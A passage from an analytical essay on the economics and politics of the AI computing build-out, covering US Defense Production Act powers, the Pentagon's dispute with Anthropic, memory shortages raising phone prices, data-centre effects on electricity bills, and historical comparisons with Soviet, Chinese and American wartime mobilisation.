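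The allocation power goes further, letting the president decide how to divide the whole supply of a material or service. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, cites research by the former military judge James Baker showing that governments have barely used this power since the Korean War. Priority orders, however, are routine in defence procurement, including for software and computing services. The government has therefore probably received some computing equipment ahead of other customers already, but no one has reported an order that took a significant number of AI chips away from commercial customers.

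Some of these powers may no longer be in force, as most were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew them for five years but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but the Senate still had no matching bill in August. Three weeks after the deadline, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported a new payment towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. This shows that funding continued, but the power to give orders is a separate part of the act. Even if that power has lapsed, as it did for some weeks in late 2025, the Selective Service Act of 1948 provides another legal basis for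 priority orders.

### The threat against Anthropic

The best-known attempt to use the Defense Production Act on AI concerned a model, not hardware. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Officials said that if the company refused, the government might compel it under the act or declare it a supply-chain risk.

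The legal argument depended on whether Claude without restrictions was an existing product, because the regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no other version. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government, but he thought an order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product.

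Democratic senators objected that Congress had never meant the act for this purpose. Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using it "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In the end the government did not invoke the act. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

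The dispute is an example of what happens when an American AI company refuses the government. Anthropic lost a customer and received a damaging label, which is more than a company loses by turning down a subsidy. But it kept its property and its model, and its managers were not imprisoned. A similar demand for hardware would have a stronger legal basis, because an order for the next thousand servers off a production line would be for something the factory already sells, which is the ordinary use of the act.

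The administration has invoked the act more readily for other industries, including minerals in 2025 and energy and munitions in 2026. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for the 2027 financial year, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020. The largest items the Congressional Research Service mentions are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Chip factories may use some of the chemicals and minerals, and extra gas may power data centres, but computing power is not the main purpose of the request.

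### The Pentagon as a customer

The armed forces have their own AI plans, but they are small buyers by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or up to $800 million in total. That is about 0.25% of the $320 billion that four large American technology companies were investing that year, according to Phenomenal World. For the 2026 financial year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles. Neither figure measures what the armed forces spend on computing power, and classified programmes may add a good deal.

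The government no longer dominates the chip market as it did in the early 1960s, when it could shape a product by deciding what to pay for. Today the Pentagon mostly buys chips and models that companies developed for other customers, so it has had to negotiate the terms of use.

In a war the government might want much more computing power. The Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements would work much like a DX order, but with the terms settled beforehand. They could also cover computing time in existing data centres, which would be useful because new chips take months to make. If these agreements became common, civilian data centres would serve as a military reserve, and it would be hard to say how much American computing power was for civilian use.

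### Does all this amount to direction?

Critics on the free-market right think the government already directs a good deal of industry. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The argument can be extended to AI hardware. A company such as Nvidia needs export licences, wants tariff exemptions and sells to cloud companies that need federal permits, so officials may be able to get what they want from it without issuing an order. Baker makes a similar point about the act, that simply having a power can be enough for officials to get results through "consultation".

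Phenomenal World suggests that technology companies often influence the government instead. In its account, companies that wanted new markets persuaded the administration to loosen its export controls, against the advice of security experts. The failure of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, fits this view. The November 2026 rule fits less well, since it restricts a profitable business and Morrison Foerster expects it to have major consequences for many industries. However, the exemption for American buyers will reduce the rule's effect on the largest cloud companies.

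Both accounts describe a close relationship between government and industry, but neither shows that officials decide how much computing power the country builds or what it is for. The American build-out is mainly private investment, which the government encourages and justifies on grounds of national security. Without the subsidies and land offers, the cloud companies would probably still build most of their data centres, perhaps more slowly and in other places. The government has more influence over fabs, where the grants, the tax credit and the Intel stake may have changed what companies decided. It has the most influence over who may buy American chips abroad.

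This could change quickly in a crisis, because the law already allows priority orders and defence suppliers use them routinely. The Congress that convenes in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, may tighten chip export controls further, require chips to be tracked, and decide whether to renew or narrow the Defense Production Act.

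## Who goes without because of the AI build-out?

China raised its investment rate by 18.9 percentage points between 1957 and 1959, largely by cutting what people ate and bought. AI spending is much smaller relative to today's economies. China's draft data-centre programme would take 400 billion yuan a year, or 0.29 per cent of 2025 national output, which the country's statistics bureau put at about 140 trillion yuan. Trivium China puts the largest American cloud companies' capital spending at $760 billion in 2026, equal to about 2.5 per cent of 2025 US output, which was nearly $31 trillion by official figures.

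| Spending | Amount per year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Chinese programme | 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| The same, with power-grid upgrades | 1,000 billion yuan | 0.7% |
| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 2026 | 680 billion yuan | 0.5% |
| Largest American cloud companies, 2026 | $760 billion | 2.5% |

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that the programme excludes private companies' spending, so the second and third rows do not overlap. Together they come to 1.2 per cent of Chinese output.

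The comparison with 1957–59 is rough. The Great Leap figure is an increase, while the modern ones are totals that include spending the companies would have made anyway. China's statisticians in the 1950s also left most services out of national income, which made investment look like a larger share of it. The American figure covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and some of the money is spent on data centres abroad. If a quarter of it were, the share spent at home would be under 2 per cent. Even at 2.5 per cent, the whole American build-out is less than a seventh of the increase China forced through in two years.

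Households therefore have little reason to fear a general fall in consumption on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. But spending that is a small share of national income can still buy up a large share of one scarce input, and the people who need that input may be much poorer than the average American.

### Memory and the cheap phone

Memory makers can process only so many silicon wafers a month. They can use each wafer for the ordinary memory in phones and laptops or for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, which is more profitable. Micron, one of the three main suppliers, has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as many wafers for the same capacity. For every 30 gigabytes of ordinary memory a factory gives up, it therefore gains about 10 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

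AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary memory. Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026* says the shortage worsened in mid-October 2025 and that the market researcher IDC expected this shift in production to last for years. According to ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*, the shortage also arose partly because manufacturers had invested too little after demand fell at the end of the pandemic.

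Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that by December 2026, long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders had taken about half of the available capacity for working memory and flash storage. The table gives IDC's forecast from that month. The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and the PC total for 2025 are calculated from the forecast's growth rates.

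| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped (millions) | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Smartphones under $200 (millions) | 533 | – | about 180 |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

In 2026, the average phone price rises by about 29 per cent, and shipments of phones and PCs each fall by about 14 per cent. The loss is almost entirely at the bottom of the market. Shipments of phones under $200 fall by 353 million over two years, while shipments of more expensive phones rise from 734 million to 773 million. Some of the more expensive phones will be the same models at higher prices, since a phone that cost $180 in 2025 may now cost $220. Shipments from Apple, which sells few cheap phones, fall by only 2.8 per cent in 2027, while Android shipments fall by 15.8 per cent.

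The change in what people buy also exaggerates the rise in the average price, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. Suppose that phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025, which would put the average for the others at about $690. If neither price changed but the cheap phones' share of the market fell from 42 to 19 per cent, as IDC expects, the overall average would still rise from $455 to about $585. People who wanted a cheap phone would still be worse off, but more than half of the increase forecast by 2027 could come from the fall in cheap phones' share of the market.

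Phones under $100 may not come back. In February, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called that part of the market, some 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical". They expected shipments to fall most in the Middle East and Africa, by 20.6 per cent.

These are forecasts, and IDC has revised them a good deal. In February it expected phone shipments to grow by about 2 per cent in 2027, but by December it expected them to fall by 12.6 per cent. Its forecast for phones under $200 in 2027 dropped from 285 million to 180 million in a single revision, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Its forecast for 2026 was slightly better in December than in August, when Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecast a 16.7 per cent fall. IDC now expects no relief before the second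 half of 2028, and thinks new factories will probably supply AI and servers first.

The number of people left without a phone will be smaller than the fall in shipments, because many will keep an old one for longer or buy second-hand. The shortage hurts most where people are buying their first smartphone, since they have no old one to keep.

### Do data centres raise household electricity bills?

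Who goes without electricity is less obvious, because a new customer can make power cheaper for everyone else. Household prices cover the cost of generating electricity and the fixed cost of power stations and lines. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year, each of which costs 5 cents to generate. Customers pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then uses another 200 million kilowatt-hours a year and pushes the generating cost up to 6 cents, but the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls from 10 cents to 8.3, so the price drops to 14.3 cents. If the data centre also needs new lines and plants costing $40 million a year, the price rises to 17.7 cents.

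*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds that the first case was typical in the United States from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison between states could mislead. The study therefore uses a map of the interstate highways planned in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, but the plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity prices once population and income are taken into account. On this evidence, doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 3.5 per cent.

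That estimate is fragile. The highway map predicts the location of data centres only weakly over the full period. It predicts location better for 2019 to 2024, but the estimated effect for those years is half as large. Comparing changes within each state without the map gives a fall of only 0.3 per cent. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund, though their result is consistent with the economics of fixed costs.

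Other studies find small increases. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from an energy think tank, describes University of Southern California research that found no significant effect at the large investor-owned utilities. Prices rose mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, which are less able to protect themselves against wholesale price swings. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania in which prices rose three times as much for industrial customers as for households. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) covers a third study. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulates which power stations would have run without data centres and estimates the effect on wholesale prices. It assumes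 that energy makes up half of the retail price.

| Source | Effect of data centres on American household prices |
|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Doubling capacity lowered prices by 3.5%, 2015–24 |
| NCEA | Doubling a utility's capacity went with a 0.62% rise, 2015–25 |
| Nordqvist | Rise of $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or about 1%, 2020–25 |
| EconoTimes | Rise of 2.1% |
| Kay and colleagues | Rise of 1–3%, implied by a wholesale rise of 2–6% |

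A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.50 more at the Harvard and Pennsylvania rate. Most Americans would not notice that on a bill of around $165.

Some local effects on electricity prices are much larger than the national average. Kay, Reaser and Taylor find that data centres raised wholesale prices by more than 10 per cent in the region around Virginia, but by less than a dollar per megawatt-hour in Texas, where developers had built a lot of new supply. In North Dakota, which had spare wind power, prices fell as large customers arrived, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

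The worst case is PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions, usually three years in advance, to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor told Utility Dive that data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, 46 per cent of the total. In the first seven months of 2026, the added cost came to $10.48 per megawatt-hour. If suppliers passed all of it on evenly, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay over $9 extra each month, about six times as much as at the Harvard and Pennsylvania rate.

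Much of that money pays for capacity to supply data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that forecast data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the industry in the December 2025 auction. If the companies cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

Who pays for the grid infrastructure is a separate dispute. Researchers at Cornell estimate that data centre growth cost four large American grids $8.25 billion in infrastructure in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that the data centres paid $3.12 billion of this and residents paid most of the rest. Poorer rural households paid a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

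The studies that find the smallest effects mostly cover years when grids had spare capacity. According to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates*, the EPRI study's biggest weakness is that it stops before 2025, when the AI boom was still young. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced projects by 2030. Household prices in the peak season would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month for the same household. Building gas plants next to the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. Not all of these projects will go ahead, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, but it suggests that the small effects found so far are a poor guide to the rest of the decade.

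### Universities, schools and the price of an answer

It is harder to show that the build-out has taken computing power away from universities, small firms or public bodies, though academics do have far fewer AI chips than companies. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic researchers about their equipment, then tested what it could do. They found that four chips could reproduce a small language model in 18 days, where its makers had used 64 chips for three days. That is encouraging for small models, but not for the largest ones.

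A university may lack chips because its budget is small. Blaming the build-out would require evidence that cloud companies' demand had raised chip prices or waiting times, and that universities bought fewer chips as a result. Economists have measured such effects for electricity, but no one seems to have done so for AI chips. Given the idle local centres in China, smaller users there may suffer more from unsuitable machines than from a shortage of them.

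The evidence is better for ordinary computers. IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7 per cent in 2027. A school that could buy 2,000 laptops in 2026 would then get about 1,730 for the same money. Schools tend to buy cheap models, and *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) describes how rising memory costs are driving these off the market.

Despite these losses, consumers have gained from a sharp fall in the price of AI services. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a PhD-level science test, the cost of running a model that scored 75 per cent fell from about $300 per thousand questions in January 2025 to 40 cents within 18 months. More than a billion people use AI, many of them without paying. Neither the Soviet Union in 1932 nor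 China in 1960 could offer its consumers anything comparable so early in its investment drive.

Better software would have lowered the cost of each answer even with fewer data centres, so the build-out deserves only part of the credit. But more data centres let companies serve a billion people at once. A small firm that could never have trained a model can now rent a very good one. A university can too, but renting does not let its researchers train a large model of their own.

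The people who benefit from the AI build-out are often not the people it hurts. Someone in a rich country may pay a little more for a phone and get a capable assistant for free. Someone who needed a $90 phone to get online, and can no longer afford one, can't use the assistant either.

### Does investment hold down consumption in China?

Chinese household consumption is about 40 per cent of national output, according to official figures, compared with about two-thirds in the United States. The economist Michael Pettis blames the low share on policies that transfer income from households to producers, such as low interest on savings and wages that lag behind productivity. Companies and local governments then invest what households would have spent. On this view, a state data-centre programme is another such investment.

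Marcos Chamon and Eswar Prasad, in *Why Are Saving Rates of Urban Households in China Rising?* (2010), put more weight on families' own decisions. They found that urban households were saving more because they had to pay for more of their own housing, education and health care. Other economists think the official figures understate consumption, especially of housing. These explanations can all be partly true. A government that builds chip factories instead of hospitals gives families a reason to save, even if it doesn't hold down their wages.

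The AI programme is too small to raise or lower household consumption much. It would cost about 285 yuan, or $42, per person per year. If all of that came out of household consumption, consumption's share of output would fall from 40 to 39.7 per cent. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the government plans to pay mainly by issuing bonds. When companies are short of orders, that borrowing can fund work for people and machines that would otherwise be idle, much as Soviet factories in Allen's model took on villagers with little to do. Industrial policy as a whole, which the IMF economists put at about 4 per cent of output, is more likely to be holding down consumption.

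### Losing to a higher bid or to an order

AI companies drew memory chips away from phone makers by offering more for them, without any official ordering it. A phone maker can still outbid a data centre for a few chips if it needs them badly enough. Under a government order, such as the priority orders that American law allows, the favoured customer comes first whatever anyone else would pay.

In practice the difference can be slight. When cloud companies have booked half of the industry's capacity for years ahead, a small manufacturer may find nothing to buy. Cristiano Amon, the head of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, complained that the problem went beyond price, telling reporters that "the issue is just availability" (China Daily, 2026). Electricity is also a mixed case. Bidding sets the wholesale price, but regulators decide who pays for new lines, and a household cannot switch to another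 grid without moving.

American households can fight some of these decisions because regulators and politicians make them. The NCEA brief cites polls in which the share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28 per cent in summer 2025 to 53 per cent a year later. Towns have passed moratoriums, and opposition has led developers to cancel some major projects. In March 2026 seven technology companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the cost of the companies' electricity.

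PJM's monitor, Joseph Bowring, says the companies cannot keep this promise under the grid's present rules, and wants a separate auction for data centres that do not bring their own power. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) likewise recommends reforms that make data centres bear the costs and risks of serving them. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought commitments such as minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers, so that other customers do not have to pay if the demand never arrives.

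Most people who lose out to AI today can at least buy less or find a substitute, which Chinese villagers in 1959, tied to their communes, could not do. But the political influence of those who lose out today varies greatly. A household in New Jersey can complain to a regulator and vote against a governor, while a family in Nigeria that can no longer afford a smartphone has no vote in the countries where the cloud companies decide how much memory to order.

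## Did the sacrifice buy military security, and would it with computing power?

The best argument for heavy-industry priority is that defeat in war can harm a household far more than ten years without new shoes. Stalin made this argument in a 1946 speech, quoted by Kontorovich, in which he said the country could not have defended itself without heavy industry. Germany had invaded in June 1941 intending to starve, enslave or kill a large part of the Soviet population. If the steelworks of the 1930s decided the outcome of the war, they were worth a great deal of lost consumption, though that would not show that Stalin had to build them the way he did.

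### Soviet arms production against Germany

The Soviet Union produced more of almost every type of weapon than Germany did, except warships. The table shows Soviet output as a multiple of German output, using figures from Harrison (2000), *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1940–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
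| Guns | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Combat aircraft | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The Soviet lead was greatest in 1942, when Soviet factories made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns and German factories made 6,200. The lead also mattered most then, because the war in the east was evenly balanced until the summer of 1943. Germany had largely caught up by 1944, when it was already losing.

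Soviet industry was no stronger than Germany's at the start of the war. About 33 million people worked outside farming in the Soviet Union, similar to Germany's roughly 29 million. Estimates of Soviet industrial output per worker range from at most 40 per cent of the German level to about 80 per cent. Germany then invaded and captured much of the Soviet Union's industrial territory.

Harrison attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. One Soviet factory built 15,000 Il-2s, more than a tenth of the country's wartime aircraft. At the beginning of 1944 Germany was still producing 42 types of aircraft and the Soviet Union 18. German officers kept asking for specialised and improved weapons, while the Red Army accepted simpler ones if they were sturdy and plentiful. Harrison reaches this explanation by ruling out the others, and he admits that the figures for comparing the two production systems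 are limited.

### What the 1930s contributed

Between 1928 and 1940 the stock of plant and equipment in Soviet machine-building and metallurgy grew more than eightfold. Without that growth, Soviet factories could hardly have made 24,700 armoured vehicles in a year. The weapons built in the 1930s were a much poorer investment. Harrison (2009) reports in *Industry and the Economy* that the country built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. These weapons did not deter Hitler, and a large proportion of those in service in June 1941 proved unusable or were lost almost immediately.

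The experience of making the weapons outlasted them. During the 1930s the government had forced arms factories to adopt standard, interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers who liked to keep improving each design. By 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had cost in 1940. Harrison finds it hard to see how Soviet workers could have learned mass production without building all those doomed tanks. American workers had learned it by making cars, but few Soviet households could have bought one.

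Collectivisation also had a military benefit, which the growth models leave out. In the First World War, Russian peasants kept their grain and the towns went hungry. During the Second World War, the state took its share first, and besieged Leningrad was the only Soviet city to suffer famine. But the violence of collectivisation turned peasants against the government, and Harrison thinks this violence mattered a great deal to the millions who wavered between Stalin and Hitler.

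The planners had too narrow an idea of what an army needed. They favoured steel, cement and electric power, and neglected communications. The Red Army fought the first part of the war with poor communications between units and commanders, and later imported radios, field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable from the United States.

They had also put many arms factories where Germany could reach them. Soviet war plans assumed that the army would hold the frontier, so nobody had prepared to evacuate the plants behind it. On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of a Leningrad tank factory to look into moving it to the Urals. The first wave of evacuation, which lasted until the end of 1941, involved more than 1,500 enterprises. Together with a smaller wave in 1942, it may have moved an eighth of Soviet industrial assets. The Kharkiv tractor factory was delivering tanks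 again after seven weeks, but some plants stood idle until the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

By 1942 the war was taking more than 60 per cent of national output. Total consumption had fallen to half its 1940 level, and the country was not replacing worn-out equipment. Harrison doubts that it could have kept this up for more than a few months. American and British aid supplied about 5 per cent of the country's resources that year and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons, but it came to depend on foreign trucks, fuel and food. According to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin said privately that the Soviet Union would have lost without this help. But the aid would have been little use to a country without its own army and industry.

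Heavy industry and the allies were therefore both probably necessary for the Soviet victory. It is much less clear that the country needed to build heavy industry the way Stalin did. In Allen's simulations, an economy that kept the investment programme but let peasants trade freely produced nearly as much by 1939. Such an economy could probably have built the tank factories, although its grain supply would have been less secure in a war. About 25 million Soviet people died in the war, so even a successful build-up did not make the country safe in any ordinary sense.

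### The American conversion

The United States took a different route. In 1939 it devoted less than 2 per cent of its output to war and had fewer than 200,000 men in its army. In *Industrial Mobilization*, Gropman describes soldiers training with broomsticks for rifles and trucks for tanks. By 1944 the war took 40 per cent of output, and aircraft production had risen from 5,865 a year to 96,379. Harrison (1990) found in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945* that the Soviet Union made more munitions than either Germany or Britain but far fewer than the United States.

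Carmakers stopped making cars in February 1942, and American munitions output approached its peak at the end of 1943. The conversion thus took about two years, but preparation had started earlier. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Many of the plants were new. Aircraft factory floor space grew from 13 million to 167 million square feet, and the government created a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing after Japan cut off natural rubber supplies.

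American households gave up new cars and accepted petrol rationing, but their total spending rose. National output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944, partly because more than eight million people were out of work in 1940 and could be hired. The War Production Board, which oversaw the conversion to war production, concluded that Americans had suffered "inconvenience, rather than sacrifice". Idle labour had also made Soviet industrialisation easier, but the United States began with far more food and machinery.

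The government's first attempt to direct materials went badly. Officials rated contracts by urgency, and factories had to fill the most urgent ones first. But an official who gave a contract the top rating, A-1, could not be blamed if it was late, so A-1 contracts multiplied. In response, the government added higher grades, up to AAA. When every contract has top priority, factories can't use the ratings to decide which to fill first. The rated orders that American law allows today face the same danger.

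The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this system with rationing of steel, copper and aluminium. The army, the navy and other agencies stated how much they needed, and the War Production Board reduced the requests to fit the supply. Each agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed numbered allotments, much like ration tickets, to their suppliers and on down to the metal mills.

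The plan came too late to deserve the credit many historians give it for saving the war effort, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) show in *The Paradox of Planning*. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its peak. They also tested monthly output for sudden changes in trend and found that most kinds of production sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943, with no general acceleration when the plan began. Metal was no longer very scarce by then, and in the third quarter agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they had received.

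Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush. Government orders drew companies into making weapons, and output then rose as fast as they could build factories. Their evidence covers only one plan, so it does not show that every control was useless. The ban on making cars, for example, did free factories and workers for the war.

The American case shows that a country can arm quickly without years of deprivation if it already has a large civilian industry and enough time. Two oceans protected American factories, and the Soviet Union and Britain were fighting while the United States built. The Soviet Union did not have that time in 1941, because German troops were approaching Moscow within four months of the invasion.

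### China's Third Front

China prepared for a war that did not come. In early 1964 its planners were drafting a five-year plan that gave more weight to food, clothing and other everyday goods. But Mao feared an attack by the United States, which was becoming more involved in Vietnam, and later he increasingly feared one by the Soviet Union. He insisted on building a defence industry far inland, in what he called the Third Front. The government put steelworks, arms factories and railways in the mountains of the south-west and north-west, and told managers to scatter their workshops and hide some in caves.

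The Third Front avoided the Soviet mistake of leaving factories near the frontier, but it was very expensive. One factory's workshops might be several valleys apart, and parts had to be moved between them on poor roads. By official figures, the programme took about 205 billion yuan between 1965 and 1980, nearly 40 per cent of the country's investment in capital construction. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was still 10 to 15 per cent lower than it would have been without the programme. A government review in 1984 judged 48 per cent of the larger plants and institutes successful and 7 per cent outright failures. Most of the rest worked below capacity because they lacked transport, power or equipment.

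The money spent on China's inland factories was not necessarily wasted just because no full-scale war came. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in 1969, so the danger was real. But there is little evidence that the factories deterred anyone. China's nuclear weapons probably did more for its security and cost much less.

### The cost of parity

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders set out to match American nuclear forces. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. But maintaining military parity requires continual spending, because the rival keeps adding and improving weapons. It also takes a larger share of a smaller economy's output. If a rival's economy is twice as large and the rival spends 6 per cent of its output on defence, the smaller country must spend 12 per cent to match it. If the larger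 economy then grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2 per cent, the smaller country's share must rise to about 13 per cent after ten years.

Nobody knows exactly how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. Its published budget for 1988 was about 20 billion rubles, but the next year Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion. Some Soviet economists thought even this was far too low.

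| Estimate | Period | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 1988 | 2–3% |
| CIA, before it revised its estimates | early 1970s | 6–8% |
| Gorbachev's figure | 1989 | 8–9% |
| CIA, after the revision | early 1970s | 11–13% |
| CIA, later estimates | 1980s | 15–17% |
| Some Soviet economists | about 1990 | 20–25% |

In 1976 the CIA about doubled its estimate of the burden that military spending placed on Soviet citizens, mostly because it had learned that Soviet industry used far more resources to make each weapon than analysts had thought. The army itself was no stronger than Western governments had believed.

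Allen estimates that the arms race explains at most half of the later slowdown in Soviet growth, but the military burden lasted for decades after the war that was supposed to justify it. Nuclear parity with the United States gave Soviet leaders prestige and a stronger position in arms negotiations. It was not strictly necessary for safety, because deterring a nuclear attack requires only that enough weapons survive it to strike back.

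### Does computing power decide military strength?

The case for giving computing power priority today depends on four premises: that computing power decides military strength, that a rival will build it, that a country that falls behind cannot catch up later, and that civilian demand alone will not produce enough of it.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, a former fellow at the Washington research centre, accepts much of this. It argues that computing power should be the main measure of technological competition between the United States and China. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Harithas writes that many planners think the first country to get it will dominate for a century.

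Some evidence already suggests that more computing power would strengthen an army. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale. An army with more chips could run more copies of such a model and so search more of an enemy's systems at once. More chips would probably help in the same way with other work, such as analysing satellite pictures.

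But armies also need equipment that data centres cannot supply. Rhodium Group notes that China dominates the supply of the magnets, batteries and important raw materials needed for drones and robots. A country with the best models but too few electric motors would resemble the Red Army, which had plenty of steel but not enough radios. Higher output also does not decide a war by itself. In 1941 the Soviet Union was making more tanks and aircraft than Germany, but it nearly lost because the German army was better organised and attacked by surprise.

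CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. But it doubted that national totals are what matters, arguing that China needed only enough chips in one place for a single company to match the leading American models. Computing power is therefore likely to be an important part of military strength, but a country's total is a poor guide to how much military strength it gains.

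### Will the rival build, and can a latecomer catch up?

China is building AI computing capacity, and its government wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030. A Chinese planner can point to even larger American investment, but that does not mean China is trying to match the United States chip for chip. The largest American cloud companies are spending $760 billion in 2026. Matching that would take about 3.7 per cent of Chinese output, at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's report on the draft data-centre programme, and still would not buy parity because Chinese chips are weaker.

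CSIS compares China's position to nuclear deterrence, where a smaller force can be enough. Rhodium Group thinks China is putting more effort into spreading cheap, capable models through its economy, partly because American export controls limit its supply of chips. But Chinese companies have not given up on the most advanced models. In July 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, told staff that the company was still pursuing AGI. The second premise therefore holds in a weak form, since China will build a good deal of computing power, but perhaps not enough to justify an unlimited response.

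The third premise is the most important, because a lead that rivals can soon erase is worth much less than a permanent one. CSIS expects that by 2030 a single leading model may need millions of chips to train, more than China could assemble from smuggled, older and domestic ones. Leading companies have also begun using their models to help develop the next ones, which could let the leader pull further ahead. The Soviet chip industry set a precedent by falling further behind as the race went on.

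Progress in AI models, however, shows that a country can catch up while it has much less computing power. In his Alexander Hamilton Society essay, Pham warns that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones from years to months, though he presents this as a reason for urgency. Rhodium Group expects China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months, and describes the American hope of locking in a lead as hubris.

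Falling costs help latecomers too. If costs keep falling at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 13-fold a year, a country with a third of its rival's computing power could do the same work about five months later. This is a rough illustration, because the estimate covers the cost of running models, and the cost of training a new leading model may not fall at the same rate. Five months could also matter a great deal in a crisis.

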